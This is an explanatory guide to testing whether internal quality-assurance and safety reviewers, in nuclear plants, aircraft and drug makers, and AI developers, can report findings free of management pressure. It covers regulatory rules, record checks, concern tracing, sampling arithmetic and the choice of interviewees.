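# Verifying the independence of internal quality-assurance and safety review functions

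## What independent internal review is and why outsiders test it

An internal review function is a group of employees who check their company's work for quality or safety and report what they find. In a nuclear plant's quality assurance department, inspectors and auditors check whether designers, welders and operators followed procedures. At a United States aircraft maker, employees called unit members approve work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The safety team at an artificial intelligence (AI) developer tests new models for dangerous abilities and reports the results to management.

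Internal reviewers are paid by companies that want to sell electricity, deliver aircraft or launch AI models, and a serious finding delays those companies' work and costs them money. A reviewer is independent if they can reach, record and escalate a finding without managers rewarding or punishing them for its content. An employee can have that freedom, but a clean reporting line to the chief executive on the organisation chart doesn't guarantee it. The difference can be hard to see from outside, because the reports may show few problems either way. Regulators rely on those reports because they cannot inspect everything themselves, so they have reason to send someone in to learn whether a reviewer who found a serious problem could have reported it.

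That inquiry involves three questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether the structure protects reviewers. Reporting lines, control over pay and the authority to stop work are mostly documented, so a tester can check them by reading. The second is whether reviewers speak up in practice. The tester has to ask them, because only they know what they kept to themselves. The third is whether managers decide findings on the merits. To check this, the tester has to trace a particular finding to the decision that closed it and see whether the reasons were technical.

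### The rules in nuclear power

The structural requirement has been part of US nuclear regulation since 1970. It is in *Appendix B to Part 50* of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, among the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants. Criterion I, on organisation, requires quality assurance staff to assure that a suitable programme exists and works, and to verify that other people did safety-related work correctly. They must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify quality problems, to start, recommend or provide solutions, and to verify that the solutions were carried out. They must report high enough in management to have that freedom, "including sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for quality assurance at a site must also have direct access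 to the managers they need.

Under Criterion I, the organisation "may take various forms" because plants differ in staff numbers, locations and kinds of work, but the reviewers must have the required authority and freedom. A tester therefore cannot determine compliance by comparing a company's organisation chart with a model chart. The reviewers do not have to come from outside the company. Appendix B also requires that the people who verify a design be different from those who drew it, though they may work for the same organisation, and that auditors have no direct responsibility for the area they audit.

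Appendix B's provision for stopping work is the hold point, a stage in a job beyond which nobody may proceed without the consent of a designated representative. The nuclear industry's own quality standard, NQA-1, is broader. In the wording reproduced by EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, reviewers need the freedom to ensure that further processing, delivery, installation or use is controlled until someone has properly dealt with a defect.

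On 1 July 2026 the NRC issued a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would let applicants who meet certain conditions choose a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B. Appendix T would grade quality requirements by how much each part of a plant contributes to safety and risk. Appendix B would stay in force for everyone else. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

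The NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) addresses whether staff speak up. It followed the work of a review team that the NRC set up in 1993, after questions about how well it dealt with retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job, pay, prospects or standing because that person raised a concern. The NRC said it expects a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees feel free to raise concerns with their own management and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. This matters because colleagues who believe that someone suffered for raising a concern may withhold their own, and the plant then loses information unrelated to the original dispute. The NRC also noted that many nuclear employees, including quality assurance staff, hold jobs that exist to find deficiencies, and that supervisors under pressure to cut costs may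 seem less receptive when a concern would bring expense or delay.

The 1996 statement created no new requirements. Some commenters had called the draft too prescriptive, and the final version lets each company decide whether to run a separate channel for concerns. The ban on retaliation is binding, however, and a 2005 NRC notice lists twelve parts of the regulations that contain it. The NRC can take civil or criminal action against a company and the manager responsible, while the Department of Labor handles the employee's remedy.

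Fear can spread through a department without any proven retaliation. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment". Its inspection manual, as quoted in Atomic Insights' *Congressman Upton to Chairman Jaczko*, defines the term as a workplace where employees perceive that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns, whether raised with the employer or with the NRC. An event, interaction, decision or policy change can cause it. Because the definition depends on what employees perceive, a workplace can meet it even if managers have good intentions. The term applies only when the perception extends beyond isolated employees.

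### Sound structure, silent staff

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, operated under Appendix B like every other US power reactor, so on paper its quality staff had authority and organisational freedom. In 2002, the head of its reactor pressure vessel was found to have degraded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) lists Davis-Besse and Millstone, in Connecticut, among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them. By that account, the plant failed on both questions that an organisation chart cannot answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists is an advocacy group and a critic of the NRC, but the regulator's response is consistent with its account. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency responded to Davis-Besse by strengthening its ability to detect weak safety culture, and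 its inspectors have had guidance and procedures for assessing safety culture since 2006.

If some staff at a plant will not talk to the regulator, an interviewer who hears no complaints there has learned rather little. In a later case, at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, some operations employees told the NRC in 2016 that they might hesitate to raise safety issues with their supervisors, their managers "or even the NRC", according to an agency text reposted by Kearney (2016). The NRC responded with a "chilling effect" letter, which is meant to make sure a company acts to restore a workplace where people can raise concerns.

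The NRC, to take another example, has long run formal programmes through which employees can register disagreement with its positions and have that disagreement evaluated. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a 100-page internal study of reprisal and chilling effect, written by the official who had managed those programmes for many years. Lochbaum, then writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded from the study that the agency had a chilled work environment, a condition it polices in others. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) mentions in passing that the NRC has since overhauled its programme for differing views.

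Reviewers may stay silent for reasons other than fear. In guidance on the 1996 policy, the NRC recognised that willingness to raise a concern also depends on how well the company resolves concerns and on whether senior managers can detect and prevent retaliation. A reviewer whose last four findings led to no action may feel safe and still not report a fifth. A tester who asks only about fear will miss this reviewer, whose silence reflects a weakness in how managers decide findings.

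### Undue pressure and ordinary disagreement

Undue pressure is an attempt by someone with an interest in the outcome to change, delay or suppress a reviewer's finding by means other than evidence. Open threats are easy to recognize, but most other forms resemble things managers routinely do for good reasons, so a tester has to know what the legitimate version looks like.

| Form of pressure | What the manager does | The ordinary practice it resembles |
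|---|---|---|
| Open threat | Tells the reviewer that a finding will cost them their job or promotion | None |
| Narrowed scope | Takes a component or a test out of the review once problems appear in it | Setting the scope before work starts, with written reasons |
| Short deadline | Allows days where similar reviews had weeks | One deadline for all reviews, with room to record what went unchecked |
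| Endless questions | Sends the finding back for more proof until the product has shipped | Naming a specific gap in the evidence and accepting the answer |
| Reassignment | Moves the reviewer after an objection and has a replacement sign | Rotating staff on a plan older than the finding |
| Withheld pay rise | Marks the reviewer down as slow or difficult | Rating all reviewers by the same criteria, however many problems they find |

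Timing and comparison with other reviews are the main ways to tell the columns apart. A reassignment planned in January is hard to attribute to a finding made in March. A short deadline needs explaining if only one review out of thirty had one, and that was the review with bad news. Retaliation overlaps with undue pressure but isn't the same thing. It may come after the finding is final and still put pressure on everyone who saw it happen.

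Reviewers make mistakes, and the NRC accepted in 1996 that not every concern is valid or significant for safety. A manager with the authority to decide may legitimately overrule a reviewer by answering the technical point, recording the reasons, and leaving the reviewer free to take the matter higher with no harm to their position. The reviewer's protection does not depend on being right. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* places a high value on employees being free to raise potential concerns "regardless of the merits of the concern". A tester should therefore judge separately whether the reviewer was correct and whether the company treated the reviewer properly, because a company can be in the wrong for punishing someone over a false alarm.

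NRC regulations allow an employer to dismiss or discipline an employee who has raised a concern, provided it does so on other grounds. The 1996 statement offers advice for the dispute that tends to follow. The company may continue the employee's pay and benefits while it reconsiders (a "holding period", which is voluntary on both sides). Where privacy and the law allow, it may also tell colleagues that management reviewed the action, why it was not retaliation, and that it still wants to hear concerns. Both steps leave records that an outsider can later check.

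### How independence wears away

Pressure of the kind in the table comes from a manager acting on a reviewer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more dangerous loss of independence is one that no individual causes. The argument draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual drift in which people come to treat a practice that breaks a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. The people involved may be competent and sincere. She contrasted this drift with the view that managers weigh the gains from breaking a safety rule against the costs and decide to break it.

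Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms. First, production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and gradually shifts the burden of proof to whoever argues for caution. Second, people take each success without an accident as evidence that the practice is safe. Third, division of labour and long reporting lines keep warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Fourth, regulators and the companies they regulate get used to working together, and oversight loses its independence.

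The *Challenger* disaster shows how a safety review can fail without anyone threatening the reviewers. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the booster rockets over several years, but each shuttle that returned made the next flight easier to approve. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching in the cold forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. The engineers had objected through the proper channel to people who could stop the launch, but they now had to prove that the flight was unsafe, whereas NASA once had to establish that a flight was safe. To learn whether a company decides findings on the merits, a tester should ask which side had to prove its case and whether that has changed over the years.

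The case studies (the other two are the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) are good evidence of how such drift proceeds. They cannot show how often it ends in disaster, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, because the three organisations were chosen from those that had failed and been investigated in detail, leaving out companies with the same four features and no accident. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which broadens the evidence but still doesn't show how often drift ends in disaster. Their own account does not fully support their claim that in all three cases individuals raised concerns properly and "were overruled through appropriate processes". The claim fits *Challenger*, and it fits the 737 MAX, where FAA managers overruled the agency's own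 engineers. But their account of Three Mile Island contains no overruled reviewer. It describes how operators improvised around faults and how information never reached anyone with authority.

For AI developers, the argument is even weaker as proof, but it gives a good reason to investigate. Barkett and colleagues point out that developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and that safety researchers have left several companies, complaining that products came first. They concede that the same facts fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". They propose a partial way to tell the two apart, which is to check whether revisions to a company's safety policies follow new safety information, as they should if it is learning, or competitors' moves, as they should if it is drifting.

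Drift also limits what interviews can reveal. A reviewer who joined after the standard slipped never knew the earlier one, and will answer honestly that nobody ever pressured them. Older records may be the only remaining evidence of the earlier standard.

### The order of work

A test of independence starts with writing down the company's claims in a form that could turn out false, such as "the safety team can delay a release" or "no product manager has a say in reviewers' pay". The tester then checks the documents, which settle much of the question of structural independence and supply the names, dates and disputed findings needed for specific interview questions. Next, the tester interviews current and former staff to learn about pressure that was never documented. The tester then surveys the whole review unit anonymously, with questions based on the interviews, to find out whether the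 problems a few people described are widespread. Finally, the tester returns to the original claims and judges each one.

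## Checking the documents

Each claim that a tester writes down at the start should name a post, an action and a period, so that records can disprove it. For example, "since January 2025, no one responsible for a release date has set a reviewer's bonus" is false if such a person signed even one bonus approval form in that period. Records could also disprove "nobody lowers the severity of a finding without new technical evidence" or "the board hears of every finding that managers overrule", but "our reviewers are independent" is too general for any record to disprove.

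Each claim needs careful wording, because a company can satisfy it literally and still defeat its purpose. For example, a programme manager, who answers for the delivery date, may never set a reviewer's bonus but may supply the rating that the personnel department uses to calculate it. The claim should therefore cover anyone who contributes to the decision. The tester should also ask a senior manager to confirm each claim in writing before the company hands over any records. Otherwise, if the records contradict a claim, the company can say it meant something narrower.

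### Which records to request

The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) is a procedure for inspecting plants where staff may be afraid to speak up. Inspectors read roughly the previous 18 months of allegations made to the NRC, concerns that employees raised with the company, and entries in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for logging and fixing problems. Eighteen months is too short to reveal a slow drift in standards. Organisation charts, charters and budgets are brief, so a tester can request five years of those with little extra work.

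| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Organisation charts for each year | A review team that now reports to the manager whose work it checks |
| The review function's charter, with earlier versions | Powers that the company removed or weakened, and who approved the change |
| Papers on hiring, rating and dismissing the head of review | Influence by a manager with an interest in the release date |
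| Budgets requested and budgets granted | Cuts that fell only on review, or that followed an unwelcome finding |
| Pay, ratings and promotions of all reviewers | Worse treatment of those who objected |
| Requests to stop or delay work, with the replies | Whether reviewers use their authority, and whether managers respect it |
| Overruled findings | Who overruled them, for what reasons, and whether the reviewer could appeal |
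| Successive drafts of reviews, with their edit history | Conclusions that became milder without new evidence |
| Severance and confidentiality agreements | Terms that discourage former reviewers from talking to outsiders |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | The same manager or team appearing in several cases |

Some of these records are hard to interpret on their own. A budget that stayed flat for three years is a concern if the number of products doubled and the head of review asked for twice the staff. The list includes the budget requested so that the tester can compare it with the budget granted.

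Pay and promotion records need a comparison group, and the numbers are usually small. Suppose a company has 30 reviewers, six of whom objected to a release in the past two years. It promoted eight reviewers in that time, none of them objectors. If all 30 were equally likely to be promoted, there would still be about a 13% chance of this happening. The pattern justifies reading the six objectors' personnel files, but it is weak evidence of retaliation.

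The tester should request every file in a category, because managers can tell who has been talking from a request for one engineer's emails from one week. The NRC warns its inspectors not to reveal the contents of employee concern files, or the identities in them, to plant management, and tells them to redact any copies they need. The tester should ask for direct exports from the tracking system, because a printed report usually lacks the edit history. If the system numbers concerns in sequence, the company should explain any missing numbers. It should also list whatever it withholds, with reasons, and disclose how soon it deletes chat messages.

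### How auditors judge internal auditors

A company's outside auditor may use the work of its internal auditors, but must first judge how competent and objective they are. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, covers this in Auditing Standard (AS) 2605. The outside auditor considers whether the head of internal audit reports to an officer senior enough to ensure that findings receive proper consideration and action. The head should also have direct access to the board, the audit committee or an owner who manages the company, and report to them regularly. The outside auditor also considers whether that body or owner oversees decisions about the head's employment.

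AS 2605 also points to policies that bar internal auditors from auditing areas where their relatives hold important posts, where they recently worked, or where they will work next. The same precaution makes sense for safety reviewers. A reviewer who will soon join a product team has a reason to please its manager, so a tester should compare transfer dates with review dates.

Most of this concerns the internal auditors' position in the company, and the outside auditor may learn much of it from management. The standard doesn't specify how thoroughly to test whether the arrangements work in practice. But it does expect an outside auditor who plans to rely significantly on the internal auditors' work to test some of it first, by re-examining the same items or examining similar ones, and to compare the results. A safety tester can do the same by having an outside engineer reinspect welds that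 the company's reviewers passed. This works even if no employee is willing to talk, although a bad result could be due to either poor skill or pressure on the reviewers.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets standards for the profession. Under its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board should approve the internal audit function's charter and budget and authorise the appointment and removal of its head. At least once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the function is independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence. The IIA's examples of possible impairment include restricted access to records, a budget too small for the work, and managers who press auditors to suppress or change findings. The IIA also presumes that auditors lack objectivity when they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

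The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the views of the managers they audit. It also warns against measuring auditors by the number of findings they make, which would reward them for exaggerating. But under its standards, the board only gives senior management input on the pay of the head of audit. A company can therefore follow the standards while its chief executive sets that pay, so a tester who wants to know about pay has to read the pay file.

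If the board or management refuses one of the expected protections and the head of audit disagrees with the reasons, the head should document the refusal and make the record available to an external assessor. A tester should request this record early. Much of the other evidence the IIA suggests is minutes, charters and signed declarations. These show that a meeting happened or that an auditor declared no conflict of interest, but an auditor who is afraid of losing their job may also sign the declaration.

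In a letter to the PCAOB in August 2026, the IIA (2026) complained that AS 2605 is largely unchanged since 2003 and that the use of internal auditors was not among the PCAOB's potential focus areas. It wants outside auditors to judge internal auditors by whether they conform to the IIA's own standards, and to count its professional certificate as a sign of competence. The IIA clearly stands to gain from both changes, but they would probably make judgements more consistent, and the IIA says that outside auditors would still need sufficient evidence of their own. For a safety tester, though, checking that reviewers conform to a standard is a poor substitute for repeating some of their work.

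### What drug makers must give their quality units

US drug-manufacturing rules let reviewers make decisions themselves, whereas internal auditors report to others who decide what to do. In the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also decides on procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and it can check production records for errors that nobody has fully investigated. The company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing, and staff must follow them. *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

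In non-binding guidance from 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that the quality unit should normally remain independent of manufacturing and product development. The word "independent" does not appear in section 211.22 itself. In very limited circumstances, one person may do both production and quality work, and the FDA then recommends that another qualified person who takes no part in production periodically review the quality work.

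The unit must approve or reject, so its decisions leave signatures and dates that a tester can compare. The trade article *New Warning Letters* reports that the FDA criticised the company Rxhomeo because the operators who made its drugs also authorised their review and release. A tester would find this by comparing the names on the production records with those on the release forms.

Dates are the main evidence in the FDA's *KC Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2026), a warning letter to a maker of sterile drugs. The company kept making and releasing products after failed media fills in June, September and November 2024. In a media fill, staff run a nutrient liquid through the production line in place of the drug to see whether microbes get in. The FDA also found the company's investigations inadequate and its explanations of the causes unsupported. An inspector can detect the continued releases by comparing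 the dates of the failures with those of later batches. The dates don't show why the products were released. Managers may have pressured the quality unit, or the unit may have believed a poor explanation.

A tester should find out early whether reviewers can reject a product or only advise against it. If they can only advise, there may be no rejection forms to count, and the evidence is in how managers replied to the advice.

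### Tracing one concern

Concern tracing means following one recorded concern from the day it was raised to the decision that closed it. In an invented example, a company that makes emergency diesel generators for nuclear plants has promised a delivery on 27 March. One of its quality engineers tests 20 starting relays, the switches that start the engine, and three fail to close at the lowest battery voltage the specification allows.

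| Date and time | What the files contain |
|---|---|
| 26 February, 15:20 | The engineer emails the test results to her supervisor |
| 2 March, 10:12 | She opens a concern in the tracking system, rates it "high" and asks the company to hold the delivery |
| 3 March, 09:40 | The quality manager asks the design team to reply by 10 March |
| 11 and 16 March | The engineer sends reminders, and there is no reply on file |
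| 17 March, 16:00 | The programme manager holds a meeting titled "Relays: path to closure" without the engineer, and nobody files minutes |
| 17 March, 18:52 | The quality manager lowers the severity from "high" to "low" and leaves the comment field blank |
| 18 March, 08:30 | The quality manager changes "3 of 20 relays failed" in the draft report to "some variation in relay performance" |
| 19 March, 11:00 | The company moves the engineer to another project |
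| 20 March, 17:45 | A colleague closes the concern with the note "Acceptable, see meeting of 17 March" |
| 27 March | The generators leave the factory |

1. **Find the true starting date.** The email came four days before the entry in the tracking system. The supervisor may have asked for a repeat test, which would have left its own data, or may have asked the engineer not to log the problem. A tester who began with the tracking system would have missed the delay.

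2. **Mark who had an interest in the outcome.** The programme manager, who answers for the delivery date, first appears on 17 March. For two weeks before that, almost nothing happened. In the three days after it, the severity fell, the report changed, the engineer moved and the concern closed. Such a cluster of events is worth investigating, although an approaching deadline also leads people to deal with genuine problems.

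3. **Look for new evidence behind each change.** The severity dropped less than three hours after the meeting began. If the design team had calculated that the battery can never fall to the voltage used in the test, the lower rating might be correct. That calculation should then have a date no later than 17 March. If its file history begins on 24 March, someone probably wrote it to justify a decision already made.

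4. **Check the missing replies.** The design team never answered the original question or either reminder. It may have answered by phone or in a chat channel, so the tester asks for those messages before drawing a conclusion. The tester also checks whether the team ignores everyone or only people whose concerns threaten a delivery.

5. **Test the reason for closing the concern.** "See meeting" does not explain why three failed relays are acceptable. Without minutes, nobody can check what the meeting decided or who objected. The tester should also find out whether the colleague who closed the concern had seen the test data, and why the engineer didn't close it herself.

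6. **Follow the engineer.** The tester checks whether the company had planned her transfer before she raised the concern. Her next appraisal and bonus belong in the trace as well, even if the company decided them months later.

7. **Compare the case with others.** Suppose the company recorded 40 concerns rated "high" in the same period. If this is the only one whose rating fell without a comment, the case stands out. If 25 of them did, the company may keep poor records or may put pressure on reviewers routinely, and the files alone won't settle which.

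The tester can use the trace to ask the quality manager what they learned between 16:00 and 18:52 on 17 March, though the trace does not prove undue pressure. A manager who decided on the merits should be able to name the evidence.

The NRC has its inspectors do a shorter version of this. They search recent concerns for signs of a chilled work environment and for conditions that could produce one, such as schedule pressure, large backlogs, postponed repairs or supervisors who discourage reports. When they find such a concern, they read the file to see how the company responded and whether it completed the repairs or other corrections. They do the same when an employee describes an incident in an interview that matches a logged concern.

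### How many records to read

A full trace can take hours, so at a large company the tester has to work from a sample. An exception is a record that contradicts one of the written claims, such as one showing that someone lowered a severity rating without new evidence. If a fraction *p* of the records are exceptions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an exception rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

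A tester who finds no exceptions in 59 randomly chosen records can say with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below about 5%, because if the rate were 5% or higher, a sample of that size would have no exceptions less than one time in twenty. Even with this result, dozens of records in a set of 1,000 could contain exceptions.

| Exception rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Random records needed, with no exceptions |
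|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If all the records are clean, dividing three by the number of records gives the approximate upper limit on the exception rate. If one of the 59 records contains an exception, the limit rises to about 7.8%, and the tester would need 93 records with only that one exception to bring it back to 5%. The exception itself also deserves attention, because one suppressed safety finding can matter more than the rate.

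Reading more records quickly adds to the review time. The NRC estimates 40 to 80 hours for its whole procedure, including interviews. At one hour per record, reading 59 records would take more time than the low estimate and about three-quarters of the high one.

Random sampling is also inefficient when pressure is concentrated on a few findings, as it is likely to be. Suppose that a company has 600 records, of which 30 could have delayed a release, and managers suppressed six of those 30. Even if all six left visible traces, a random sample of 59 of the 600 records would have only about a 46% chance of including at least one of them, while reading the 30 records that could have delayed a release would find all six. The sensible plan is to read every record of that kind and take a random sample of the rest, in case someone labelled a serious concern as minor.

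With only 40 decisions in total, the tester should read them all. If managers suppressed two of them, a random sample of 20 would miss both about a quarter of the time. The tester would have to read 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is only nine fewer than reading them all.

### When the records are silent

This arithmetic applies only to pressure that leaves a trace in the files. Much pressure leaves none, since a manager can tell a reviewer in a corridor to drop a finding. If only one case in four leaves a visible mark, a clean sample of 59 still limits the rate of visible exceptions to about 5%, but the true rate of pressure could be as high as 20%. Nobody knows in advance what fraction of cases leaves a trace at a particular company, but a tester can estimate it roughly later by counting how many of the cases staff describe in interviews appear in the records.

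Concerns that nobody wrote down are harder to find, because no sample of records can include them. An empty log may mean that the reviewers found no problems, or that they found some but didn't trust the company enough to record them. The tester therefore needs evidence from outside the log.

The tester can compare the reviewers' log with repair records, customer complaints and accident reports. If customers report cracked housings in June, and the reviewers inspected those housings in March but logged no concerns that month, the tester should ask why. The tester can also compare the log across years. Suppose that reviewers recorded 60 concerns a year until a new manager arrived and only four in the year after, while the number of inspections and repairs stayed the same. If better products had caused the drop, repairs should have fallen too. A complete absence of minor concerns is particularly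 informative, because complicated work nearly always produces some, even when its quality is good.

Concerns missing from the log may appear in other reporting channels. If employees send concerns to a regulator or an anonymous hotline but record none with their own managers, they probably distrust the internal route. The NRC has its inspectors note which routes employees hesitate to use and compare the company's own safety culture assessments with what staff tell them. But a hotline with no calls is as ambiguous as an empty log, because employees may have no concerns or may distrust the hotline too. The tester then has to rely on interviews, an anonymous survey and repeated inspections.

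Repeating the reviewers' inspections is the most direct check, as long as the tester also obtains their worksheets. If an outside engineer finds no defects in a good sample of the products that the reviewers passed, the empty log is more believable. If the engineer finds defects that aren't in the worksheets, the reviewers may have missed them. But if the worksheets list them and the final reports don't, the reviewers saw the problem, and the tester should ask who decided to omit it.

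## Choosing which current and former staff to interview

If pressure left no trace in the files, the tester can learn of it only from the reviewer or a colleague who knew. The choice of interviewees therefore limits what the interviews can reveal. If three members of a 30-person review team have been unduly pressured, and a manager who knows this picks ten of the others, even a skilled interviewer will hear from none of the three.

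A company can skew its list of interviewees without meaning to. A head of department who has to suggest ten people will probably think of experienced, articulate staff who have time that week and get on with management. Letting the company approve someone else's list, as OpenAI has done with outside assessors, has the same weakness because the company can remove names.

How interviewees are chosen also affects what they feel able to say. Reviewers nominated by their manager may feel they owe the manager a favorable account, while reviewers the tester picks at random can truthfully tell colleagues they were selected by chance.

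### The NRC's method

The NRC controls who is interviewed under procedure 95003.02, its guidance for assessing a nuclear plant's safety culture. The assessment is part of a larger inspection for plants in column 4 of the NRC's action matrix, which sets the amount of inspection according to a plant's performance. In May 2026, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) revised the criteria for entering column 4, so the inspection may now apply to different plants.

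The NRC's assessors draw names at random from rosters that include contractors, sampling separately within each functional group, such as operations, maintenance or engineering. Sampling within groups ensures that small groups are represented. At a site with 600 people, 30 of them in quality assurance, a random 10% sample of the whole site would include three quality assurance staff on average, but sometimes one or none.

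The assessors plan to interview about 20% of workers and supervisors in the groups most closely associated with the problems that led to the inspection, and about 10% in the other major groups. They also plan to interview the head of every functional group and all the managers above them.

Two assessors each lead a separate focus group with people from the same function. If both hear that supervisors discourage reports, the finding is less likely to be due to one assessor's style or one talkative participant. If a function has too few people for two groups (the NRC gives chemistry as an example), the assessors can combine it with other functions or interview its staff individually. For staff who have to stay on shift, such as control room operators, the NRC suggests seeing one or two people at a time.

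The company still has some influence, because it helps choose substitutes for people who are unavailable. The NRC accepts shift work, holidays, sickness and "press of duty" as reasons for absence, and a manager can nearly always find urgent work for someone. At the start of each focus group, the assessors check that the right people have come and question any substitutions. They also ask any supervisors among the ordinary staff to leave. A tester can reduce the company's influence further by drawing a reserve list at the same time as the main one and filling each gap with the next name on it.

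The current version of the procedure dates from 16 April 2025, and the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for its inspection manual still listed it on 28 August 2026. According to its revision history, the 2025 revision removed the appendices' separate document numbers and made editorial updates. The NRC (2019) version has the same wording on random selection and small groups.

The NRC's method needs two changes for use on a review team. First, a tester should interview reviewers individually, because combining small groups into one focus group could put quality inspectors in the same room as the engineers whose work they inspect. The NRC also advises against focus groups for sensitive topics or when participants worry about anonymity, and both are likely when the subject is undue pressure. Second, the sampling fractions need to be higher for a small team, because the procedure is designed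 to find attitudes and behaviour that are consistent across a group, and undue pressure may have affected only a few people.

### How much ten interviews can detect

Suppose the tester draws ten names at random from the team of 30 with three pressured members. The detection probability is the chance that at least one of those three is drawn and tells the tester about the pressure.

If everyone is candid, only the draw matters. The chance that the first pressured person is not among the ten is 20/30. If the first is not, the chance is 19/29 for the second, and then 18/28 for the third:

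20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28 = 0.281

The ten interviews therefore miss all three people 28% of the time and include at least one of them 72% of the time.

The candour rate is the share of interviewed staff with experience of undue pressure who tell the interviewer about it. The hesitancy of staff at Watts Bar suggests that this rate is unlikely to be 100%. The next table assumes it is 50%.

| Pressured people among the ten | Chance of this draw | Chance that they all stay silent | Chance of both |
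|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 100% | 28.1% |
| One | 46.8% | 50% | 23.4% |
| Two | 22.2% | 25% | 5.5% |
| Three | 3.0% | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The last column adds up to about 57%, which is the chance of hearing nothing, so the detection probability falls from 72% to 43%.

Interviewing all 30 people removes the risk that a sample misses the three who have something to admit, but all three may still stay silent. If each has a 50% chance of admitting it, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the detection probability is 87.5%. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of silence is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the detection probability falls to about 49%.

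| People interviewed, out of 30 | If all admit it | If half admit it | If one in five admits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 10 | 72% | 43% | 19% |
| 20 | 97% | 71% | 35% |
| 30 | 100% | 87.5% | 49% |

The NRC's higher fraction, 20%, would mean six interviews in this team and at best an even chance of finding anything. The same fractions work better in large groups because the number of interviews matters more than the percentage. In a department of 200 with 20 pressured members, a 10% sample means 20 interviews, which would have about an 89% chance of detecting the pressure if everyone is candid and 65% if half are.

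In a team of 30, the tester should interview everyone. This also protects the interviewees, because nobody stands out for having met the tester. Even then, the tester has a 95% chance of detecting the pressure only if the candour rate is at least 63%. Since there is nobody left to add, the tester can improve detection further only by changing how the interviews are conducted.

These figures assume that pressured people decide independently whether to talk. Three reviewers who work for the same manager have probably heard the same stories about what happens to people who complain, so their decisions may well be linked. In the extreme case, either all three talk or none do. Interviewing all three is then no more likely to detect the pressure than interviewing one. The chance is 50% if the candour rate is one half and 20% if it is one in five.

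Nobody knows the candour rate in advance, but the tester can estimate it afterwards from cases in the records. If the files show that four reviewers came under pressure, and one of them mentions it before the tester does, the estimate is 25%. With only four people, this estimate is very rough, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. People whose cases are on file may also be more willing to talk than people whose cases were not recorded.

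### Random draws, roles and referrals

In a larger review function, where interviewing everyone would take too long, the tester has three ways of choosing people.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Estimating how common pressure is | Can easily miss a rare problem |
| Selection by role | Finding out what happened to a particular finding | Leads only to cases that left a trace in the records |
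| Referral by other interviewees | Reaching people whom no list or file points to | People tend to name friends who share their views |

To select interviewees by role, the tester starts from the concerns they have traced. In the relay example, the tester would want to interview the engineer, the quality manager, the programme manager, the colleague who closed the concern and someone from the design team. The tester should also look for less obvious witnesses, such as the assistant who arranged the meeting or a reviewer who declined to sign what someone else later signed.

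A request for only those people would show the company which concern the tester is investigating, and might suggest that one of them had complained. The tester can hide the reason for the request by adding randomly drawn names to the list.

Referrals are useful because colleagues often know about pressure that isn't recorded in the files. The NRC's sample interview questions include whether staff know of anyone who was reluctant to raise a concern or who suffered for raising one. Such questions can make a small sample much more likely to reveal a case. Suppose that each of the three pressured people in the team of 30 has confided in two colleagues, all six of them different people. Nine members of the team could then report something. If each victim or witness has a 50% chance of answering candidly, ten random interviews would reveal at least one case 83% of the time, compared with 43% when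 only the victims can report it. If the chance of candour is 20%, the figure rises from 19% to 47%.

Second-hand accounts can be wrong, and several people may be repeating the same rumour. Under the NRC's guidance, assessors cannot consider information from a single interviewee unless other sources validate it. The tester should try to reach the person directly involved, without revealing who mentioned them, or find a document that confirms the account.

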